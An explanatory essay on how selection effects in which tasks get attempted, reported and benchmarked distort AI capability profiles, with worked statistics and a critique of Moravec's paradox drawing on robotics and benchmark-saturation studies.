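# How the choice of tasks in AI research distorts the picture of what AI can do

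## What a capability profile is and how task selection enters it

An AI system's capability profile is its pattern of performance across different kinds of task. Companies, governments and researchers use such profiles to judge what AI can do now and to guess what it will do next. They have to infer the profile from results on particular tasks, which somebody chose, perhaps because they looked feasible or because a computer could mark the answers. The chosen tasks are not a fair sample of all tasks, so the inferred profile can differ from the true one. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way cases enter the data depends on what is being measured.

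A task is a piece of work with a stated goal, such as parking a car between two posts, where one can in principle judge success or failure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. A capability profile describes how well an AI system does on different kinds of task, for example well at arithmetic but poorly at drawing. An ordering claim is a claim that AI will master one kind of task before another, for instance that computers will drive lorries on motorways before they drive taxis through old town centres.

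*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a task a little more strictly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs that a dataset specifies by example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the phenomenon, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from school mathematics, and the scoring rule gives credit only for an exact match. People care about the reasoning but see only the word problems, which Bean and colleagues describe as effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible problems.

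### Jagged ability

A profile is jagged when a system does well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a user getting a crisp, correct answer to one prompt, then a confident wrong answer to another that seems similar. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

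But it is people who judge which tasks look similar or equally easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind, explicitly defines jaggedness relative to human abilities, which are also uneven. A system is jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the typical human one, so a system that scored far above people on everything would still count as smooth if it followed that pattern.

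They propose to measure the departure by subtracting the human average from the system's score on each task and dividing by the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). They cap each result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score cannot dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks in the profile. In their illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.20 on a mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. It scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, so the index for the two tasks is 1.50.

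Morris and colleagues use only two tasks because they offer the figure just to show the method. The index depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. Adding a third task on which the model stands half a standard deviation above people would lower it to about 1.23, even though the model is unchanged. The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The baseline for the mathematics contest comes from experts, and a baseline of ordinary adults would have made that spike look taller.

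### From all tasks to the record

Between all possible tasks and the evidence that a forecaster reads lie five steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. Someone attempts the task. People try what looks feasible, interesting or profitable, so whole kinds of work may go untried.
2. The attempt succeeds or fails. A lucky or memorised answer can pass for ability, and a clumsy prompt can make an able system fail.
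3. Someone reports the result. Successes make better papers and announcements than failures do, so failures tend to disappear.
4. Someone turns the task into a benchmark. Builders prefer work that a machine can check cheaply, and other work stays unmeasured.
5. Developers train on the benchmark, or on tasks like it. Scores on the tested tasks can then climb while ability on untested ones lags behind.

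The fourth step can mislead even when the benchmark covers the right subject. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that benchmarks take effort to build and that most capabilities of interest have none. Some capabilities, such as writing beautiful poetry or organising one particular person's calendar, may never have a good one.

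The choice of tasks can also affect training, which changes the system itself as well as people's view of it. Eriksson and colleagues stress that benchmarks influence how developers train and adjust their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many models may have been trained on benchmark data itself. Either way, a benchmark that began as a fair sample of a larger set of tasks can stop being one, because its tasks have become easier for the system than the tasks left out.

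### The size of the error

A little notation makes the damage measurable. Let Y = 1 if an AI system succeeds at a task and Y = 0 if it fails. Let S = 1 if the task reaches the record, meaning the evidence that the forecaster reads, and S = 0 if it does not. The true success rate is the average of Y over all tasks, written E[Y]. The forecaster sees the average over recorded tasks only, written E[Y | S = 1]. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives the difference between them in a form that covers any population (Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*):

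E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(S, Y) / P(S = 1)

Here P(S = 1) is the share of tasks on record, and Cov(S, Y) is the covariance, which is positive when successes are more likely than failures to be recorded. The average over recorded tasks is E[SY] / E[S], or recorded successes divided by recorded tasks. Subtracting E[Y] gives (E[SY] − E[S]E[Y]) / E[S], whose numerator is the definition of the covariance. The formula holds however the tasks were selected, as long as the recorded results are correct.

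So the two averages agree exactly when the covariance is zero, which means that tasks the system succeeds at are just as likely to reach the record as tasks it fails at.

Suppose a system succeeds at 300 of 1,000 tasks, and the record includes 60 of the successes and 35 of the 700 failures. The forecaster then sees 95 tasks with a success rate of 63%, although the true rate is 30%. Successes were four times as likely as failures to be recorded (20% against 5%). For right-or-wrong results, multiplying the true odds of success by this ratio gives the recorded odds. Here, 300 to 700 becomes 1,200 to 700, which is a success rate of 63%.

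Sheer volume of evidence is no cure. Meng rewrites the error as a product of three terms:

ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

In this version, ρ is the correlation between S and Y, f is the share of tasks on record, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. If the record covers one task in ten thousand and the true success rate is 50%, a correlation of just 0.005 lifts the recorded rate to 75%, even if the record holds a million tasks.

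Random selection does help. Meng compares sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if someone has stirred it, and random selection is the equivalent of stirring. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) explains that if every task has the same chance of selection, the correlation is zero on average over repeated draws. Without such a design, no one can confirm from the record alone that the correlation is zero, because the record contains no outcomes for the missing tasks. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators draw their cases at random with known probabilities. This is practical for a benchmark whose items the evaluator already holds, but much harder for "everything AI might do".

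An ordering claim can be wrong if selection treats the two kinds of task differently. If successes are four times as likely as failures to be recorded for both kinds, both success rates look too high but their order stays the same. If the ratio is four for the first kind and one for the second, true rates of 40% and 50% appear as 73% and 50%, which reverses the order. Selecting on two properties at once can even create a correlation between them that does not exist among tasks at large. This is called selection-induced correlation, or Berkson's paradox.

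### Whether AI can do it at all, and how often

This arithmetic doesn't affect whether AI can do a task at all, because one genuine success settles that, however many failures went unreported. A proof is correct whether it came on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. Repeated failures, however, don't establish that AI can't do a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt, so it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do some dangerous task.

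Measuring how often AI can do a task, rather than whether it can do it at all, requires counting every attempt, including failures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines two standard measures: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) applies them to an AI agent (a system that carries out actions by itself) that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. The gap can be far wider. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent tries, and readers told only about that success could not work out the success rate.

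Not everyone agrees that one success is enough to say a system "can" do a task. Harding and Sharadin think that an ability requires reliable success. They imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, but it would be silly to credit it with all those abilities. They also imagine a man who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen every vase before and memorised the labels. These cases are good reasons to insist that a success be genuine and to be wary of hand-picked examples, but they do not show that every use of "can" needs a high success rate. Harding and Sharadin themselves allow that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, success in any situation at all may be a concern. Reliability also matters less to a mathematician who needs one proof than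 to an airline that needs nearly every rebooking to be right.

Measuring how broadly AI can do something also requires a sampling frame, the full list of tasks from which researchers draw a sample and to which the results apply. Adding a pair of two-digit numbers could count as one task or as 8,100, one for each ordered pair, and the choice changes the average success rate over "all tasks". Morris and colleagues discuss several possible frames. Psychologists' theories of cognition offer some ten to twenty broad abilities, an American occupational database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Records of what users ask AI to do are another option. Each frame would produce a different profile for the same system, and none is the single correct choice.

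A shared task name can hide differences in what studies measure. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) considers a model that answers benchmark questions about legal texts and a law firm whose lawyers review memos from a product built on that model. Both involve "legal tasks", but the benchmark covers the model alone, while the firm's study covers memos that lawyers have reviewed. Even if both studies are sound, together they may not justify inferring the quality of the firm's work from the benchmark score. That inference needs support for each step and for the connection between the steps.

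### Why the order matters for safety

Some AI capabilities create dangers and others help people deal with them, so the order in which they arrive matters. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill that Forethought published in January 2026, proposes restricting AI that can automate AI research or design pathogens, and subsidising AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation, so that the helpful abilities arrive early enough to be of use. "Differential" development means influencing this order. Morris and colleagues worry more narrowly that AI could suddenly become good at finding software flaws before the operators of power grids and banks have defences ready. They add that forecasters who track only general ability will miss such spikes.

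If task selection distorts a capability profile, it also distorts forecasts that use the profile to predict which capabilities will arrive first. Suppose the research record overstates how well AI gives strategic advice and understates how well it designs chips. A government that trusted the record would expect AI to give useful strategic advice before it became dangerously good at chip design, and might learn too late that the order was the reverse.

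## Moravec's paradox and the tasks researchers find worth attempting

Moravec's paradox, the best-known claim about which tasks are easiest for AI, holds that tasks people find hard, such as mathematics, are easy to automate, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that getting a computer to adult level at intelligence tests or draughts was comparatively easy, while giving it a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". Used as a forecasting rule, the paradox implies that AI will take over scientific research before it can fold laundry.

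Moravec only compared reasoning with perception and movement. The popular version of his paradox is that, across all kinds of tasks, the harder a task is for people, the easier it tends to be for AI. Selection effects are a much bigger problem for the popular version than for Moravec's original claim.

### Moravec's observation and his explanation

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good draughts. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers and were shocked by the results. The reasoning programs worked about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained around 1990, when desk-sized computers played chess at grandmaster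 level but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable.

Moravec estimated that an average computer of the time was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal to a person in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and roughly a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of people's ancestors depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Everybody has these skills, so nobody admires them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, but they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived. His *Rise of the Robots* gives the example of mental arithmetic. The best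 human calculators are perhaps 100 times as fast as the average person, but computers are millions or billions of times faster, so the differences between people are tiny by comparison.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the explanation to forecast the order in which computers would match human abilities. He imagined human competence as a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared growing computer power to a flood that covers the lowlands first and the peaks last.

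### Erdil's order of automation

A skill's evolutionary age alone does not predict how hard it is for computers. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024), then at the research group Epoch AI, uses this example to argue that a skill must also have faced strong selection.

He starts by arguing that genes cannot specify the strength of every connection between the brain's cells. There are around 100 trillion of these connections, and recording each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes. Genes can specify the brain's general layout, some instincts and a way of learning, and each person learns the rest within a lifetime.

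Erdil then compares brains with AI systems on computing power, data and algorithms. Leading AI systems already matched or beat the brain on the first two, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms wherever people still performed better. Evolution was most likely to produce such algorithms for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, mostly perception and movement. AI should catch up sooner on skills that evolution did little to improve, and sooner still where developers can train it on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

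Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, writing and digital art, and substantial parts of senior management before it automates the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

He also proposes using differences in human ability to measure how strongly and how long evolution has selected for a skill. Long, strong selection should leave people with similar ability, and people tend to call a skill easy when nearly everyone is about equally good at it. So if the best people far outperform the median person after equal training, the skill should be automated early.

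Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Erdil's essay debated this proxy. One suggested that walking and talking seem easy only because nobody remembers learning them, and cited gymnasts and basketball players as evidence that physical ability varies hugely. Another replied that a person walking a marathon takes about nine hours, 4.5 times the record of about two, but that a similar multiple of thinking time would not let a random person beat a chess champion. This reply compares a ratio of speeds with a chance of winning, and different units could change which skill looks more variable. Ranking skills by this proxy requires a common scale, which Erdil does not supply.

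### Narayanan's grid

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in January 2026 that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he writes that a test would require a sample of tasks, ratings of how hard each task is for people and for AI, and a graph of one set of ratings against the other. The problem is the sample, as a two-by-two grid shows.

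Some tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers solve thousands of these every day, and no one writes papers about them.

Other tasks are hard for both people and AI. Narayanan lists picking hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts and building a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star to capture its energy). These tasks rarely come up because so little progress has been made on them. He adds the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved NP-complete. No one knows a method that solves any of these quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists. Researchers usually work on approximate versions instead.

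AI researchers and companies focus on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing football, make attractive tests because researchers know that they are possible and that machines can't yet do them. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI was designed to consist of such tasks. Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, are valuable because they extend what people can do, so companies invest heavily in them. Anyone who looks only at these two kinds of task will see a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI, whatever the relationship across all tasks.

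This is a selection-induced correlation. Suppose each cell of the full grid contains 100 tasks, and that tasks in the mismatched cells have a 90% chance of reaching the record, while the rest have a 5% chance.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 100 tasks, 5 recorded | 100 tasks, 90 recorded |
| **Hard for people** | 100 tasks, 90 recorded | 100 tasks, 5 recorded |

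Among all 400 tasks, AI finds half of the human-easy ones easy and half of the human-hard ones easy, so the correlation is zero. Among the 190 recorded tasks, only 5 of the 95 that people find easy are easy for AI, compared with 90 of the 95 that people find hard. For a two-by-two table, the correlation is the product of the matched cells minus the product of the mismatched ones, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. All four totals here are 95:

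(5 × 5 − 90 × 90) / (95 × 95) ≈ −0.89

The tasks in AI research that are easy for people tend to be hard for AI because of how researchers choose tasks, even though no one has misjudged the difficulty of any of them. Researchers would probably not include a task that was easy for both, so an included task that is easy for people is almost certainly hard for AI.

If the four cells start with equal numbers of tasks and mismatched tasks are k times as likely to be recorded as the others, the correlation among recorded tasks is (1 − k) / (1 + k). The example uses k = 18, which is a drastic filter, but k = 4 still gives −0.6 and k = 2 gives −0.33.

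An earlier post on a web forum reached a similar conclusion, but its author blamed the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody remembers that single-digit sums are easy for both people and computers, or that geopolitical forecasting is hard for both, because neither is surprising. The filtering happens in people's memories under this explanation, whereas Narayanan places it in the research agenda. Both filters could operate at once, and their ratios would then multiply, so two filters with a ratio of 4 each would give a ratio of 16 and a correlation of −0.88, nearly as strong as in the worked example.

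### How much selection can explain

Narayanan's argument undermines the evidence for the negative correlation but does not show that the true correlation is zero. With the inclusion chances in the example, the observed correlation would be about −0.71 if the true one were +0.5, and about −0.96 if it were −0.5. When tasks are filtered this heavily, the observed correlation depends little on the true one.

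But no one has measured those chances, and at least one of them is doubtful. AI researchers have done a great deal of work on problems that are hard for both people and machines, such as protein folding, which the forum post gave as an example, and unsolved problems in mathematics. If tasks that are hard for both had the same 90% chance as the mismatched ones, the recorded correlation would shrink to about −0.45.

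A bigger limit of this explanation is that the choice of tasks cannot change the outcome of a task that someone attempted. In Moravec's story from the 1970s, the same field used the same generation of computers to attempt both reasoning and robotics, and only the reasoning programs succeeded. The failures were on record too, so a preference for interesting tasks does not explain why picking up blocks went so much worse than calculus.

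Researchers' choice of "reasoning" tasks can still bias the comparison. Early researchers chose draughts, geometry and calculus, which have exact rules and complete information. Narayanan points out that programs of this kind broke down on real-world problems, which required common sense. Moravec also saw this, noting in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. If researchers had instead compared automating legal advice with automating the sorting of identical parts on a conveyor belt, they might have concluded that reasoning was harder.

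So the real dividing line may be between closed settings, where the rules and conditions are known in advance, and open ones. Recent evidence from robotics fits this well. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that one company's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, with 99% of them acceptable. Towels are uniform, while ordinary clothes vary, and no robot was in commercial use for folding the full range of them. The distinction also applies within reasoning, where AI mastered chess long before legal advice.

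It is too early to treat my reading of this evidence as a law of AI progress, but it suggests that the popular paradox exaggerates a smaller, real pattern.

### Whether evolution gives independent support

If there were independent evidence for the evolutionary explanation, the paradox could hold even if the list of tasks were badly skewed. Moravec offers little such evidence. He wrote that "in hindsight" reasoning seemed easier than perceiving and acting, and that this was "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms". Because he fitted this explanation to the observation afterwards, it is not further evidence for the observation.

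The account also leaves room to choose which skills count as old. Moravec placed social interaction among the last skills machines would master. Erdil classes language as evolutionarily new and therefore finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots. The two views do not flatly contradict each other, because conversation is only part of social interaction, but a theory that can place talking with people either early or late in the order does not constrain forecasts much.

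Rivière and Denain found that navigation is easier to automate in robots than manipulation. They attribute this to physics, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Evolutionary age alone would suggest the opposite, because moving through space is a much older skill than handling objects with fingers.

Narayanan also objects to the biological argument. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on abilities that animal brains developed over hundreds of millions of years, as Moravec acknowledged. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without those abilities. Narayanan acknowledges that this is speculation, and language models are some evidence against it, since they reason well in many domains without ever having had a body.

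The robotics company Physical Intelligence offers a rival explanation for the same order in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), attributing the paradox to a shortage of data. The web is full of text about mathematics, but nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and no one could put it into words. The company has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it builds robots by collecting the missing data, but the explanation does not require evolution to have optimised anything. Erdil counts data as one of two factors, which makes his account more plausible but harder to test, because the physical skills that are old in evolutionary terms are usually also the ones with little data.

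Erdil published his list before the results came in, which gives it one advantage over Moravec's explanation. AI has since advanced very quickly in mathematics and software, as he expected. But AI was already improving fast at both in December 2024, and a forecaster who knew only about data, or who extended the trend, could have named them too.

### The vision breakthrough of 2012

Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012 and 2013, when object recognition improved sharply thanks to deep learning, in which a network with many layers learns from examples. People then stopped citing vision. Narayanan emphasises this case because the main scientific ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book. Progress had to wait until researchers used graphics processors to supply enough computing power.

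Moravec's own figures suggest that chess seemed easy for computers partly because people were willing to spend money on it. He estimated in 1998 that matching the human retina would take about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). From 1960 to 1990, the typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS, so researchers were attempting vision with perhaps a thousandth of the power he thought even its first stage required. Chess was the exception, because computer companies donated their best machines to it for the prestige. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, while ordinary AI and robotics programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998.

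The breakthrough is consistent with the idea that vision is harder than arithmetic. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the objects in a photograph until the 2010s, a gap of about sixty years in the direction one would expect from evolution. But the breakthrough also shows that a long record of failure at a task is a poor guide to how much longer it will remain unsolved, and that computers can quickly master a skill that is old and was strongly selected for, once there are enough examples and computing power.

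Lists of what AI can do are selective. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a table of what AI could and couldn't do from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table omits question answering, programming and mathematics, the abilities that mattered most nine years later.

### Reasoning and robots in late 2026

Narayanan made a stronger claim than the selection argument requires. He said that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended domains such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and he called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. Later results in mathematics count against him. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the field's most famous open problems, with proofs that a computer can check line by line.

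One of Narayanan's own suggestions fits these results better than his conclusion. He proposed that a lack of verifiers might be what limits AI reasoning. A chess program gets immediate and accurate feedback on millions of games, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments. Proof checkers give mathematics feedback close to what chess has, so AI's success there is weak evidence about law. Still, calling mathematics a closed domain like chess understates the achievement, because knowing the rules is not enough to tell which ideas will lead to a proof. Scientific research falls somewhere between mathematics and law. The leading AI developers use AI for a growing share of their own research, but people still steer much of the work. On this evidence, Narayanan was wrong about mathematics, but his claim about expertise in fields without quick feedback remains open.

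Until recently, these solved problems were hard for both people and AI, so they should have received little attention. When a system solves one, the problem moves to the grid's cell for tasks that are hard for people and possible for AI, and becomes news. Problems that are hard for both therefore become examples of the paradox only once AI solves them.

Narayanan warned that people who believe in the paradox take false comfort from it, because a breakthrough in robotics could come at any time, as it did in vision. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 household challenges for robots, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Holson had looked for tasks where he thought current approaches would fail,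 for example because they seemed to need a sense of touch or many-fingered hands. In a comment in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admitted that he had been wrong about this, because the robots managed with cameras and simple grippers.

Completing a challenge once is much easier than completing it reliably. Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52% across the tasks. Rivière and Denain add that its robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key, and that the company had not shown the robot working on other locks.

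Their broader survey, from February 2026, rated 14 tasks by readiness. Of the 11 that involved handling objects in industry or the home, only warehouse picking had reached full commercial use. In the laboratory, robots could fold laundry and tidy a bedroom, but they could clean a kitchen only with significant limitations. Cooking simple meals was at an early research stage. Moravec had predicted in 1991 that robots of the 2000s might cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, so even he underestimated how hard physical work would be for robots.

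Homes have since become a test market for robots. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters report from October, describes a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoid robot. In *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years. The gap between reasoning and physical work is therefore still visible in late 2026. However, *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that outsiders have little to judge robots by except demonstration videos, and a video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

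### A fair test

A fair test would begin with a defined list of tasks to sample from, because the correlation depends on which tasks are included. One possibility is the American database of work activities that Morris and colleagues discuss. It covers only paid work, so a researcher interested in everyday life would need another list, with tasks such as tying one's own shoelaces. Researchers should sample from the list at random and keep the dull tasks.

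Next, researchers would rate how difficult each task is for people before running any AI system on it. The share of adults who reach a set standard after a fixed number of hours of training would be a better measure than intuition, since the paradox is partly about skills that feel easier than they are. The raters should not know how AI performs on the tasks, because they may remember that a task was surprisingly hard for machines and so rate it as easy for people.

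To separate the effect of evolution from that of training data on how hard a skill is for AI, biologists could rate each skill's age and the strength of selection on it, while other experts estimate how much data exists. The informative cases are those where the two factors predict different results. Vision was one such case, an old skill with plenty of data, and AI succeeded at it earlier than at handling objects. A useful sample would include many more old skills with plenty of data, as well as recent skills with little data.

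Researchers would then publish a result for every task, with the date, the system, and the money and computing power they spent. Four hundred randomly chosen tasks would be enough to settle the popular claim. If the true correlation were zero, the sample correlation would have a standard error of about 1/√400, or 0.05, so a value near −0.9 could not plausibly arise by chance.

Rivière and Denain picked their tasks partly because enough demonstrations or deployments existed to judge them. Even so, they found that no robot had attempted to assemble the inside of a PC, or to make pasta or a salad without specialised equipment. The usual grid counts such tasks as hard for AI, alongside those that many teams have tried and failed to automate. A fair test would include a serious attempt at each of them, with a budget comparable to that of the other tasks, and would record them as untried until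 then. These attempts would be the expensive part of the test.

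## How unequal effort decides what gets solved and which problems are dropped

A problem can be unsolved because it is hard, because hardly anyone has tried it, as with robots making salad, or because people tried for a while and gave up. In mathematics, some open problems have resisted generations of specialists, while almost nobody worked on some of Paul Erdős's lesser-known questions. A forecaster who assumes that every unsolved problem is hard will expect a long wait for some that may only need someone to work on them.

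### A model of effort

Suppose that each unit of effort on a problem, say a year of one researcher's time, has the same small chance of solving it, however much effort came before. Then:

P(solved) = 1 − exp(−rate × effort)

The rate measures how easy a problem is to solve, and the exponential term is the chance that all the effort so far has failed. At a rate of 0.05, 40 units of effort per problem solve 86% of problems, and 4 units solve 18%. If two fields each had 100 problems of this difficulty, and researchers put 40 units into each problem in the first field and 4 into each in the second, they would solve about 86 and 18 problems. Anyone who saw only those counts would think the second field was much harder.

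Nobody can correct this mistake from the counts alone, because the formula depends only on the product of rate and effort. In a field ten times as hard, with a rate of 0.005, researchers would also solve 18% of the problems if they put in 40 units of effort. Dividing −ln(1 − P) by the effort gives the rate, but that requires a record of how much work people did, including work that failed.

We also learn more from a failure when more effort went into the attempt. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have a solve rate of 0.05 or 0.005 per unit of effort. If it remains unsolved after 40 units, the chance that it is the easier kind falls from 50% to 14%. After 4 units, the chance falls only to 46%, so the failure is almost no evidence that the problem is hard.

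People put their effort where they expect success, which magnifies small differences in difficulty. Suppose one field has a solution rate of 0.05 per unit of effort and gets 40 units, while another has a rate of 0.04 and gets 4. Researchers would solve 86% of the problems in the first field and 15% in the second. With 22 units each, they would solve 67% and 59%. The second field is harder, but most of the original gap came from the unequal effort.

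The model's weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems in a field first, so the rate falls as they go. Teams that all try the same method duplicate each other's failures. New hardware or a new source of data can suddenly raise the rate, so that researchers start to succeed in a field with a long record of failure, with no more effort than before.

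### Benchmarks that stop moving

Benchmark results are dated, so they show when people stopped trying as well as when they succeeded. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time. Many of the others had failed to catch on, though some were probably too new to have three.

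Benchmark scores can flatten because methods stop improving, researchers lose interest, or scores reach the benchmark's maximum. The curve may look the same in all three cases, although the task is hard in the first, neglected in the second and solved in the third.

Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record benchmark scores by shape. In 460 of them the record rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat before a sharp jump. So in more than a fifth of the histories, progress came in a burst that there was little reason to expect during the flat years. We can't infer from this how often an abandoned benchmark would have had such a burst, because they included only histories with at least five record scores over at least a year, and few abandoned benchmarks would qualify.

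Researchers seem to drop benchmarks more readily than tasks. From 2019, many language benchmarks had no new records, but every established language task that Ott and colleagues mapped still had at least some. When a benchmark has no new records, researchers may only have switched to another test of the same skill.

Some results may also be missing from the website because nobody logged them. To check its coverage, Ott and colleagues read a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets, and found 14 that reported a record score. Scaled up, this implied about 291 papers with record scores, of which the website had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error alone would allow a share anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths.

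A more recent study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers 60 benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the top models and their scores are close to its ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The study found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60.

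However, their index does not distinguish between the two conditions. It is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, so a value near 1 means the models are indistinguishable. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the standard error uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. On a benchmark with 400 questions, scores of 90% and 86% give an index of 0.86. Scores of 30% and 26% give 0.92, so a benchmark on which every model fails most of the questions would count as more saturated.

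Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their index can be high even when scores are low. The 29 is therefore best read as a count of benchmarks that no longer rank the leading models well, and some of those tasks may be far from solved. The sample also excludes most of the neglected benchmarks, because any benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them.

Developers can also stop reporting results on a test because their models do so well on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models were released without reported scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a mathematics test. The strongest models had already scored close to full marks on both. A developer can leave out a score for other reasons, such as cost, but these scores are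 more likely missing because the tests were too easy than because they were too hard.

### Where researchers put their attention

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) also used data from Papers With Code, to measure how evenly researchers spread their work over datasets. Its measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a research community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. A community would have roughly that value if a fifth of its datasets accounted for 80% of the use, with use spread evenly within that fifth and within the rest. Concentration had grown since 2015, though less in language processing than elsewhere. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

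Many of the popular datasets were made for other tasks. In image generation, only about 7% of dataset use involved datasets made for that task. Koch and colleagues think some concentration is reasonable because researchers need shared tests to compare methods and good datasets are expensive. But concentration also means that years of work on "face recognition" may largely be work on a handful of photograph collections, and that faces unlike those in the collections have received far less effort than the field's name suggests.

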